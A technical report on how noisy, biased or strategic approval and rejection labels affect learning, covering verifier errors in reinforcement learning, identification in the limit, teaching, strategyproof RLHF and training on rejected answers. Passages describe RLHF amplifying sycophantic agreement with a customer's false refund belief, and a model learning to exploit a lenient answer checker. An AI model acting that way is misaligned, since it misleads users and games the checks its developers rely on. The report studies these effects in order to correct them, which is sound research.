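Automatic checks give a verdict on each answer, so their errors are false approvals and false rejections in the theory's sense. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study what these errors do to a common training method. The language model writes a group of answers to each question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes over time at the rate

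−c · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)², where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁,

c is the step size and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, the wrong answers die out. When J is zero, nothing changes on average, and when J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with artificial errors, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

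They conclude that errors with a positive J affect the speed of learning but not its final result. Their formulas suggest that the slowdown can be severe. Without false rejections, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the training time, but with any constant rate of false rejections it falls only as 1/t. Reaching a share of 0.1% then takes ten times as long as reaching 1%, instead of about three times. Near the end of training almost every answer is right, so rewards without errors would hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation would magnify the rare rejection of a wrong answer. False rejections prevent this by keeping the standard deviation large. False approvals don't have this effect because few wrong answers are left to approve.

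*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately in training on programming problems. The table shows some of its results, measured by the highest average reward each training run reached on unit tests.

| False rejections | 5% false approvals | 30% false approvals | 50% false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
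| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Performance hardly drops until both error rates are high. In the bottom right corner of the table, the rates sum to one, so the verdicts carry no information about correctness. The 0.781 there probably reflects the model's existing ability, a separate penalty for badly formatted answers, and the selection of each run's best moment. Nearly all the settings had a single run, so differences of one or two points mean little. The paper warns against inferring from the table that one kind of error is generally worse.

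Cai and colleagues tried to correct for such errors during training. Their corrected reward is

(recorded reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. But subtracting a constant and dividing by another has no effect if the training then standardises the rewards within each group, so they had to insert the corrected values after that step. Their alternative weights the training steps directly and needs only ρ₁, which they estimate by sending a random part of the rejected answers to a second checker. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, both methods beat uncorrected training and came close to training on correct rewards. The method that needs only ρ₁ was more stable when errors were frequent.

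### A limited number of false labels

An adversary can falsify whichever labels will do the most damage. The detector of Karbasi and colleagues reports that a model's range of outputs G extends outside the target set K once it receives a rejection of any output in G, and it never reverses that verdict. A single false rejection of an acceptable output in G therefore makes the verdict permanent, however many times people later approve that output. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when rejections are noisy.

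A partial fix, worked out here, is for the detector to flag G only after people have rejected more than k different outputs in G, where k is the largest possible number of outputs with false labels. If G lies inside K, this never happens, because at most k rejections can be false. If at least 2k + 1 outputs of G lie outside K, false approvals can hide at most k of them, so people eventually reject more than k. The detector can fail only when G contains between 1 and 2k unacceptable outputs. An assistant that can promise £40 can usually phrase the promise in many ways, so these failures may matter little in practice.

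The same threshold, 2k, applies to identifying the target exactly. Suppose an informant labels every possible output once, with at most k labels wrong, and the learner knows k. Then a learner can identify every candidate in a countable class if and only if any two different candidates differ on more than 2k outputs. The proof is worked out here.

The condition is enough if the learner names the first candidate on the list that contradicts the labels of at most k outputs so far. The target never contradicts more than k. Any other candidate differs from the target on at least 2k + 1 outputs, of which at most k have false labels. The remaining k + 1 or more correct labels all contradict that candidate, so the learner eventually discards it.

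The condition is necessary because the adversary can make two candidates indistinguishable to any learner if they differ on at most 2k outputs. It splits these outputs into two groups of at most k, then labels one group as the first candidate would and the other as the second would. All other labels are correct for both candidates. The stream therefore contains at most k false labels whichever candidate is the target.

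| Hypothesis class | Fewest outputs on which two candidates differ | False labels a learner can survive |
|---|---|---|
| All finite sets, and the set of all numbers | 1 | None |
| All numbers except one | 2 | None |
| A common set plus one of many separate blocks of three | 6 | 2 |
| The multiples of i | Infinitely many | Any known finite number |

A single false label is enough to prevent exact identification of Gold's class (first row), the standard example of what rejections make possible. However, for any countable class, the learner in the proof settles on a candidate that contradicts at most k labels. The target also contradicts at most k, so the two differ on at most 2k outputs. By contrast, a learner given only approvals on Gold's class can be wrong about infinitely many outputs, even when every approval is correct.

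A learner that knows only that the number of false labels is finite can succeed only if every two candidates differ on infinitely many outputs. If some pair differs on finitely many, the adversary can falsify the labels on those outputs and make one candidate look like the other. When the condition holds, the learner can add each candidate's position on the list to the number of outputs so far whose labels contradict it, and choose the candidate with the lowest total. This works because the target's total eventually stops growing, while every other candidate's total grows without limit.

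The factor of 2 arises because a false label replaces the correct one. If the correct label also appears in the stream, the candidates need to differ on only k + 1 outputs, because at least k + 1 correct labels will then contradict each wrong candidate. A company whose employees disagree about a draft should therefore keep both verdicts instead of overwriting the earlier one.

### False approvals without any rejections

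A learner that sees only approvals can also tolerate some false ones, provided every acceptable output still appears. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6, the approvals begin 24, 36, 35, 30, and the learner knows that at most one is false. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is 1, so a learner that guesses it is wrong. A learner that instead guesses the largest number that divides all but at most one of the approved numbers gets 6. An argument like the earlier ones shows that this method works for every target in the class and any known number of false approvals.

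Approvals alone can succeed even where the 2k condition fails. Suppose a broad set consists of a narrow set plus exactly two outputs, and one label may be false. An informant can label one of the two outputs "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable" whichever set is the target, so the labels may not distinguish the sets. With approvals alone, the learner names the narrow set until it has seen both outputs approved, and a single false approval cannot cause this. The method depends on the guarantee that every acceptable output appears, which still holds when a false approval adds an output to the stream. A false rejection can mean that an acceptable output is never approved.

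Producing acceptable outputs is easier still. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, credit Raman and Raman (2025) with proving that this task remains possible for every countable class of infinite sets when the text contains any finite number of false approvals. An argument worked out here shows why. If we add to the list every set that consists of a candidate plus finitely many extra outputs, the longer list is still countable. If F is the set of falsely approved outputs, the contaminated text is a correct text for K together with F, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, run on the longer list, eventually produces only new members of that combined set. Once all of F has appeared, every new member belongs to K.

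This argument fails for classes too large to list. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026) construct such a class for which a generator can succeed if every approval is correct, but every generator fails if one is false. For each number i, they find a class for which a generator can succeed with i false approvals but not with i + 1. For one of their classes, a generator can succeed with any finite number of false approvals if it is told the number, but not if it is told only that the number is finite.

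Li and Zhang found a different pattern for generators that must succeed by a deadline independent of the order of the examples. One false approval makes generation impossible for some classes. If generation is still possible for a class with one false approval, it is also possible with any larger finite number, provided the deadline may be later when more approvals are false. This holds whether or not the deadline may vary with the target.

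A steady share of false approvals is worse than any finite number of them. Li and Zhang report that Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) proved that generation is possible for all countable classes only if the share of false examples tends to zero. This rarely happens in real datasets. If staff keep wrongly approving one draft in fifty, the share does not fall.

Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, go further and let the approvals come from a distribution that fits no candidate. The learner can still look for the candidate that covers the most data. If the class is countable and a best candidate exists, the expected shortfall in coverage shrinks almost exponentially with the number of examples. But this measure doesn't penalise a candidate for accepting outputs that the distribution never produces, so a candidate that accepts every output would score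 perfectly. Without further assumptions, a learner cannot in general produce new outputs that the distribution could have produced.

Rejections are most useful when false approvals continue at a steady rate. If staff mistakenly approve the £40 promise one time in ten, a learner that sees only the approvals will keep seeing it among the acceptable answers, while one that also sees the rejections will see it rejected nine times for every approval.

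### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The correction formulas assume that the error rates are the same for every output. Suppose the rates are 5% each on nine-tenths of the railway's questions. On the rest, customers ask for refunds they are not entitled to, and they reject a correct refusal 60% of the time and approve a false promise 80% of the time. If acceptable and unacceptable drafts are spread over the two kinds of question in the same proportions, the overall rates look harmless, at 12.5% for false approvals and 10.5% for false rejections. But on the refund questions the two rates sum to 1.4, and because this is more than 1, customers approve false promises more often than correct refusals. Correcting with the overall rates does not fix this. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when error rates vary between answers, their formulas correct only the average.

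Training can also raise the error rate by making the misjudged answers more common. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted any number within a certain distance of the correct answer. The researchers then halved this range by having the checker reject all wrong answers on one side of the correct answer. The new checker made fewer errors at the start of training but led to worse results, because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. With both checkers, the false-approval rate eventually came close to 100%. A checker's average error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm the results.

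Whether a wrong reference answer causes harm depends on whether the model can produce that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls the wrong label active if the model can, and inactive otherwise. If the answer key for an arithmetic problem gives 17 when the correct answer is 12, a model that never writes 17 is rejected every time, even when it correctly answers 12. Since all its rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the problem if training compares answers within a group. A model that sometimes writes 17 will learn to write it more often. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such annotation errors are a more persistent problem than faulty checking programs, which engineers can often fix.

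Rejections can be much more reliable than approvals. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on a case nobody tested. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured this for three kinds of checker. When a language model judged its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all its rejections were right, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers. Checks of the constraints in logic puzzles caught 35–56%, and public tests of computer code caught 82–91%. For all three, a noticeable share of approvals was wrong. The rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues describe makes the opposite error, rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Developers therefore have to measure both kinds of error for each checker.

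### Correct answers that people dislike

Human judgments contain systematic errors that even unlimited data cannot remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when people prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. It assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, which rules out errors from small samples.

Suppose a customer writes that a non-refundable ticket surely qualifies for a refund. The assistant can agree or correct the mistake, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. With 11 comparisons, the correcting answer wins the majority by chance about one time in four. With 101, it does so about one time in fifty. More data therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference. With unlimited data, it scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

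Reinforcement learning then amplifies this small difference. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the assistant originally agreed 30% of the time, it will agree 39% of the time at τ = 1, 76% at τ = 0.2 and 96% at τ = 0.1.

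Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(r/τ) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When training changes the model only slightly, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average score. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, which group has the higher average score depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one.

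Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than correcting answers. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so badly written that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is −0.09. Very gentle training would make the assistant agree slightly less. At τ = 1, training instead multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.35, because stronger optimisation favours the better agreeing answers and makes the bad ones rare.

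To measure how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Differences in style may explain part of the result, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions. Companies may use much larger reward models than the ones tested.

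Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the ticket example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. Developers would need to recognise both the false belief and the agreement reliably. The penalty would also only stop agreement from increasing and would not reduce the agreement that was already there.

Leaving out the rejections would not solve the problem. Suppose half of the drafts for the refund questions described earlier are correct refusals and half are false promises. If customers approve 40% of the refusals and 80% of the promises, two-thirds of the approved answers are false. Rejections from the same customers lose their advantage here because they repeat the bias in the approvals.

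Labels from people other than the asker might help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the asker also judges the answer, since that person may share the misconception. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used came from users judging answers to their own questions.

When a reward model disagrees with people's choices, it can also be hard to tell which is mistaken. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. After training, the model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of the pairs. A separate language model agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had differed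 from it both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the human labels. The two models might also share a bias, and counting how often they agree cannot rule that out. Someone would have to check the disputed answers against the facts or an agreed standard.

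## Who chooses which outputs are rejected

A correct rejection helps the learner only if at least one remaining candidate accepts the rejected output. If the railway's staff reject an insult, which every candidate already excludes, the learner gains nothing. A teacher who picks the right outputs can therefore teach the learner with only a few rejections, while a reviewer who reads only some kinds of draft can supply millions of correct labels without settling which candidate is correct. Raters who want a particular result may also give false labels on purpose.

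### A helpful teacher

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a teacher who knows the target set and chooses which labelled outputs to show. The teacher has finished when the target is the only candidate that fits the labels. The *teaching dimension* of a class of candidates is the number of examples needed for the hardest target in it, when the teacher chooses the best examples for each target. The examples must work for every learner that names a candidate consistent with them. Otherwise, the teacher and the learner could collude by numbering the candidates and agreeing that showing output 17 means candidate 17.

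Suppose the assistant writes answers of 1 to 20 sentences, the candidates are all intervals of lengths, and the railway accepts 3 to 7 sentences. The teacher approves lengths 3 and 7, so the target must include everything between them, and rejects 2 and 8, so it can include nothing else. Four examples are enough for any interval, and all four are necessary here. With only one approved length, the interval containing just that length would also fit, and each rejection limits the interval on only one side. If the target begins at 1 or ends at 20, the teacher can omit the rejection on that side.

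No number of approvals can teach the interval from 3 to 7, because the interval from 1 to 20 also fits them all. In *Preference-based Teaching*, Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) point out that the same problem arises whenever one candidate lies inside another. In their model, the teacher and learner agree beforehand on an order of preference, and the learner chooses the one it most prefers among the candidates that fit. If it prefers smaller intervals, approvals of 3 and 7 are enough. They prove that approvals alone can work only if the learner prefers every candidate to the larger ones that contain it.

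The table shows how many examples the hardest target needs. Goldman and Kearns proved the figures for both labels in the first three rows, and the other entries follow from short arguments worked out here.

| Hypothesis class | Both labels, any consistent learner | Approvals alone, any consistent learner | Approvals alone, smallest candidate preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals of whole numbers | 4 | Impossible | 2 |
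| Boxes, with a range for each of d features | 2 + 2d | Impossible | 2 |
| Rules that require r of n properties (r below n) | r + 1 | Impossible | 1 |
| All of N outputs except one | 1 | N − 1 | N − 1 |

In the third row, the teacher approves an answer that has the r required properties and no others, which shows that nothing else is necessary. The teacher then rejects r answers that each lack exactly one required property. A learner that prefers the strictest rule needs only the approved answer.

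A default doesn't help in the last row. Each approval eliminates only the candidate that forbids the approved output, so however the learner ranks the candidates, it needs N − 1 approvals to reach the one it ranks last. With a million outputs, that takes 999,999 approvals, whereas one rejection would be enough.

A default can also help a learner more than rejections do. Suppose the refund cap can be any real number from 0 up to but not including 1. However close a rejected refund is to the cap, a slightly higher cap would still fit the examples, so no finite list of labelled examples guarantees that every consistent learner will find the right cap. But Gao and colleagues show that one approval at the cap is enough if the learner prefers lower caps.

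So rejections help a teacher most when the learner has no suitable default, or when no default would be enough, as when exactly one output is forbidden. The teacher also has to know the target. The railway's staff may judge every draft correctly without being able to state the rule they apply, and then they can't directly choose examples at its boundary. Even when the teacher knows the target, finding the shortest list of examples is computationally hard in general. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, for which a simple greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best answer.

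### A few rejections added to all the approvals

In Gold's setting, the learner eventually sees every acceptable output, and a few rejections may add nothing if nobody chooses them carefully. According to Jain and Kinber's survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (2007), Shinohara considered classes in which every candidate leaves out at least n outputs. Among these, a learner that sees every acceptable output and at least n arbitrary rejections can identify exactly the same classes as a learner that sees only the acceptable outputs.

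An argument worked out for this report shows that if any n correct rejections would be enough for a learner, it can also succeed with approvals alone. The learner treats the n smallest outputs that nobody has approved yet as rejected, and restarts its calculation whenever this list changes. Every acceptable output is eventually approved, so the list eventually stops changing and then contains the n smallest unacceptable outputs. Those are n correct rejections, so the learner's calculation then succeeds.

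One class of candidate targets contains the set of all even numbers and every finite set of even numbers. A rejected odd number is useless because no candidate contains it, whereas one rejected even number shows that the target is finite. Random rejections are better than arbitrary ones in this class. If each random rejection is even with probability at least one half, ten independent draws include an even number with probability above 99.9%.

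In *Language learning with some negative information*, Baliga, Case and Jain (1995) let a teacher choose the rejections to suit the target. If the learner receives exactly those rejections, two are enough to learn any set whose members a computer program can list. This result depends on the teacher using the rejections as a code, choosing outputs whose numbers identify a program that generates the target. Staff could similarly communicate a refund policy that is number 4,071 on a list by rejecting draft 4,071.

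They also study a version in which such codes are harder to use, because the learner may receive further correct rejections and can't tell which ones the teacher chose. If the teacher may choose any finite number of rejections, exactly the same classes are learnable as from an informant. For listed classes, this agrees with identification by enumeration, which needs only finitely many rejections. If the number has a fixed limit, raising the limit by one always makes more classes learnable. Finitely many rejections can therefore replace the endless supply in an informant if the teacher chooses them with the target in mind.

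### Correcting the learner's own guesses

Parents and raters usually respond to mistakes that a learner has already made. Jain and Kinber model this with *negative counterexamples*. The learner sees a text, one approved output at a time, and after each one names a candidate set of acceptable outputs. If that set contains unacceptable outputs, a teacher immediately rejects one of them.

A learner can identify every class on a list this way, provided it can test whether an output belongs to a candidate. It uses identification by enumeration, always naming the first candidate on the list that fits the data so far. Approvals eventually eliminate every wrong candidate except those that contain the whole target class and other outputs besides. As soon as the learner names one of these, the teacher rejects one of the extra outputs, so the learner needs at most one rejection for each candidate listed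 before the target.

Jain and Kinber prove that the learner can identify the same classes without seeing the rejected output, if the teacher says only that the guess is too large. Seeing the specific output can still save time. Suppose the refund cap is £30 and the learner starts by guessing that there is no cap. If the teacher always rejects the smallest excessive promise, it rejects £31, and the learner knows the cap after one correction. Without that rule, a rejection of £40 would show only that the cap is below £40.

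Such corrections can also reduce how often the learner changes its hypothesis. Jain and Kinber describe classes that a learner can identify with four changes if it receives counterexamples, but that may require 30 if it receives an informant. They reported in *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* that counterexamples are not enough for some classes that cannot be listed in this way, and that the learner then needs a complete informant.

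The teacher must also be able to find the mistakes. Suppose staff check only refund promises no larger than the largest one approved so far. If the cap is £30, they never find anything to reject, because every refund up to £30 is acceptable. The learner then sees only approvals and can't tell a cap of £30 from no cap. Jain and Kinber prove that this kind of limit does no harm when every candidate is infinite, because the largest approved output then keeps growing.

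Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang study a learner that, after each approval, may choose one output and ask whether it is acceptable. The learner can build its own informant by asking about outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and can therefore identify every countable class. An ordinary informant can delay an important label for any length of time. With these *feedback queries*, the learner decides when to ask about each output, so it settles by a time that depends on the target but not on the order of the approvals.

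A fixed limit on the number of questions removes this advantage. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner with such a limit is no more able to produce new acceptable outputs than one that asks nothing. The proof resembles the argument about arbitrary rejections. Instead of asking, the learner answers each question itself, with "no" unless the output has already appeared among the approvals, and reruns its calculation as more approvals arrive. The answer to a given question can change only from "no" to "yes". Because the number of questions is limited, the reruns go through finitely many answer patterns and never return to an earlier one, so the answers eventually stop changing and must then be correct.

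The same argument applies to identification, though this extension is the report's own. Gold's class contains every finite set of numbers and the set of all numbers. No fixed number of questions about single outputs is enough for identification in this class, but the learner can ask one question about a whole set, "Is every number acceptable?", to find out whether the target is finite.

Unlimited questions do help a generator with some classes too large to list. Suppose the target contains either all the negative integers or all the integers from some point upwards, and possibly others. Bai and colleagues prove that no generator can succeed on this class from approvals alone. A generator that can ask questions can produce −1, −2, −3 and so on, skipping the approved ones, and ask about each number. If every answer is "yes", all its outputs are acceptable. After the first "no", it switches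 to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and from some point on these are acceptable.

That generator queries the outputs it is producing, much as raters judge an assistant's drafts. The learner that identifies the target also queries outputs it would never produce. Raters who see only drafts are therefore well placed to find answers the assistant should stop giving, but not to find good answers missing from its drafts.

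The models also assume that approved examples covering the whole target come from a source other than the raters. If the only data are raters' judgments of the assistant's own answers, an assistant that only quotes the timetable can keep receiving approvals without ever learning that it may also explain the refund rules. Rejections can't help, because the raters have no reason to reject any of its answers.

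Jain and Kinber's teacher also finds an unacceptable output whenever the learner's guess contains one, whereas raters who read a sample of the drafts can miss unacceptable outputs that are rare. For classes that can be listed, correcting the learner's guesses gives the full advantage of an informant over approvals alone, but only if someone eventually finds an error in every guess that is too large.

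### Correct labels from only part of the outputs

Suppose the railway's assistant writes in English and Welsh. The staff who mark drafts label every English one correctly, but none of them read Welsh. Translators supply good Welsh answers, so every acceptable one eventually appears among the approved examples, but nobody ever rejects a Welsh draft.

Gold's adversary can then use only the Welsh answers. Suppose every candidate accepts the same English answers, plus either a finite set of Welsh answers or all of them. The English labels are the same for every candidate, so they don't help the learner identify the target. The learner sees only approvals for Welsh answers, so it faces Gold's class again and fails, even though it receives infinitely many correct rejections.

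Suppose nobody rejects anything in a region R, but the stream is otherwise complete and correct. By an extension of Angluin's theorem derived here, a learner can identify a countable class of candidates from such streams if and only if every candidate L has a finite subset T such that no other candidate is a proper subset of L that contains T and differs from L only inside R.

The proof follows the one for tell-tale sets. Rejections eventually eliminate every candidate that has extra members outside R, so T is needed only for candidates whose extra members all lie inside R. The condition is necessary because no rejection can separate L from a smaller candidate that differs from it only inside R.

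Rejections outside R therefore still help, but they can't distinguish candidates that differ only inside R. If R is finite, the condition always holds, because T can include every member of L inside R. The class can be as hard to learn as it was with approvals alone when R is infinite.

In a finite sample, even a small gap in the labels can keep the error from falling below a fixed level. Suppose 5% of the drafts are in Welsh, all of them are unacceptable, and this time the learner sees no labels for Welsh drafts. A rule that accepts all Welsh drafts and a rule that rejects them all fit the labels equally well. If the learner picks the first rule, its error stays at 0.05 whether it has seen a thousand labels or a billion. It could reject all Welsh drafts as a precaution, but then it would have the same error if they were all acceptable.

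Unlabelled drafts would help only if the company also had a random sample of all acceptable answers.

When every draft has some known chance of being labelled, developers can correct for the selection by *reweighting*. If a draft y gets a label with probability s(y), they multiply its contribution to the loss by 1/s(y). On average, the draft then contributes

s(y) · ℓ(y)/s(y) = ℓ(y),

which is what it would contribute if someone had labelled everything.

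For example, suppose 90,000 of the railway's 100,000 drafts concern ordinary questions and 10,000 concern refunds. Staff label 10% of the ordinary drafts and approve 95% of those, but label only 1% of the refund drafts and approve half of those. The labelled data contain 8,600 approvals among 9,100 labels, an approval rate of 94.5%. Weighting each labelled ordinary draft by 10 and each labelled refund draft by 100 gives 90,500 approvals out of 100,000, which is the correct rate of 90.5%.

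Each labelled refund draft now represents a hundred drafts, so a few unusual ones can distort the result. Weighting also adds no information about refunds. The estimate for them still rests on 100 labels, and a reward model flexible enough to fit both kinds of question mainly needs more refund labels.

If s(y) is zero, the method fails because there is no labelled draft to multiply and division by zero is undefined. If developers leave the Welsh drafts out, the reweighted loss describes only the other 95%. A random audit of 1,000 drafts from the whole output would solve the problem with little effort, since about 50 would be in Welsh, though someone who reads Welsh would have to judge them.

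Selection can also depend on the verdict itself, for instance when customers who like an answer rarely rate it. Suppose 90% of customers find an answer acceptable but only 2% of those click thumbs-up, while 20% of the others click thumbs-down. A thousand customers would then give 18 approvals and 20 rejections, a recorded approval rate of 47%. Developers can't correct this by weighting on the answer alone, because whether a customer rates it depends on what that customer thinks of it. They need to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers respond.

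### Attackers who control a share of the labels

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies an adversary who may replace each training example with probability β, choosing both the output and its label. The paper proves that when β reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, except for trivial classes. For ε = 0.05, this threshold for β is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

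A railway example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one rule allows vouchers and another forbids them, both allow timetable answers, and 5% of drafts offer a voucher. The adversary always shows a voucher with the wrong label. Out of every 21 labels, on average, 19 are for timetable answers and two are for vouchers, one correct and one false, so the data look the same under both rules. Whatever the learner decides, under one of the rules it will be wrong about vouchers at least half the time, and when it is wrong its error is 5%. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

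Random labeling mistakes fall on all kinds of output, and a learner can overcome them with enough data. A malicious adversary, however, can put every false label where it does the most damage.

Below the limit, both labels still work for every class of finite VC dimension. With enough data, the learner can choose the candidate that contradicts the fewest labels. The target contradicts at most a share β of them. A candidate with error e contradicts at least a share (1 − β)e, even if every false label agrees with it. The chosen candidate's error is therefore at most about

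β/(1 − β),

which equals ε exactly at Kearns and Li's limit. If an adversary controls 2% of the labels, the error can be kept to about 2%.

A learner that sees only approvals can sometimes withstand the same attack, by an argument worked out for this report. If the candidates are intervals and a share β of the approvals is malicious, the learner can discard a share β of the approvals from each end and accept the range that remains. With enough data, this range lies almost entirely inside the target and misses at most about 2β/(1 − β) of the acceptable outputs. Half-planes cannot be learned from approvals alone, even without an attack. Rejections therefore still make more classes learnable, but only up to an accuracy that depends on the adversary's share of the data.

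### Raters who want a particular result

Most raters with a stake in the result are less destructive than Kearns and Li's adversary. They want the assistant to behave in a way they like and will misreport only if it helps. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k such raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater compares n fixed pairs of answers, values an answer by a weighted sum of d known features, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater chooses as if the weights were different. The developers want the policy with the highest average value to the raters, measured by their true weights.

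A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever labels the others provide. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic rater can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In their proof, a rater who strongly disagrees with the rest exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. At the railway, if only the rater's preferred answer had a particular greeting, the rater could claim to value that greeting above everything else.

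Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average value, even with unlimited data. They treat the choice of a policy as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting. In their account, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, which may leave the other k − 1 with almost nothing, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

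They avoid this result by assuming that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, within some range. The method can then treat each feature separately and use the median of the raters' weights. Suppose five raters give vouchers the weights −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is −0.02, so the assistant should offer as few vouchers as possible. If the last rater exaggerates 0.2 to 1, the average becomes positive and the assistant offers as many as possible, but the median stays at −0.1.

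The median also doesn't reflect honest differences in how strongly raters feel. If the true weights were −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, the raters would on average be better off with more vouchers, but the median would be negative. The method provides no way to check whether the last rater really cares that much.

The full method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has to allow for uncertainty about the weights:

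1. For each rater, it finds the weights that best explain the comparisons (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. It builds a set of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each policy, it considers every median that these sets allow and takes the one that gives the policy the lowest value.
4. It chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves the possible gain. This guarantee requires the rater's data to cover every policy that a false report might bring about, whereas ordinary guarantees of this kind require coverage of only the best policy.

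If raters are honest or follow a strategy that is never worse for them than any other, the shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for coverage. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many raters, each would have to judge a hundred times as many pairs to keep the second term the same. The guarantee also covers only one rater's decision to misreport at a time, so three of the five raters in the voucher example could still move the median by acting together.

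Other researchers have proposed paying raters under rules that make honest answers worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. They also describe a method by Hao and Duan that gradually gives more weight to the most accurate rater, but it assumes that raters want to influence the estimated reward rather than the policy.

These results concern comparisons, but a similar rule works for approvals and rejections. The argument for this is this report's own. Suppose five raters want refunds capped at £10, £20, £30, £50 and £50, and each approves or rejects a promised refund of every whole-pound amount. If the learner accepts the amounts that a majority approves, the cap is £30. The rater who wants £20 gains nothing by rejecting every refund, because three raters still approve £30. If the learner averaged the caps instead, the same false rejections would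 lower the result from £32 to £28.

Approvals alone don't show whether the other raters disliked a promise or never saw it. If the learner accepts whatever anyone has approved, one rater can raise the cap to any amount. Rejections let the others outvote that rater. But if a single rejection is enough to forbid an output, as in identification by enumeration, the rater who wants a £10 cap can impose it by rejecting every larger promise. Rejections protect against a strategic rater only if several people judge the same outputs and no one person's label decides the result.

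## Training language models with and without rejected outputs

Researchers have trained language models on approved answers alone, on rejected answers alone and on both, and using both usually works best. Approved answers alone can come close when the model gets one attempt at each question, and rejected answers alone sometimes do better when it gets many attempts. But a model can learn from rejections alone only if its earlier training already gave acceptable answers a reasonable probability, because the rejections include no examples of them.

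### Three ways to use the same answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared the three kinds of training on mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked them. One version used only the correct answers and made them more likely, which resembles rejection sampling repeated over many rounds with a checker in place of a reward model. A second version used only the incorrect answers and made them less likely. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, used both correct and incorrect answers.

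The table shows pass@k, the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in k attempts, for k = 1 and k = 256. The AIME 2025 problems are harder than those in MATH.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Approved only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Rejected only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
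| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
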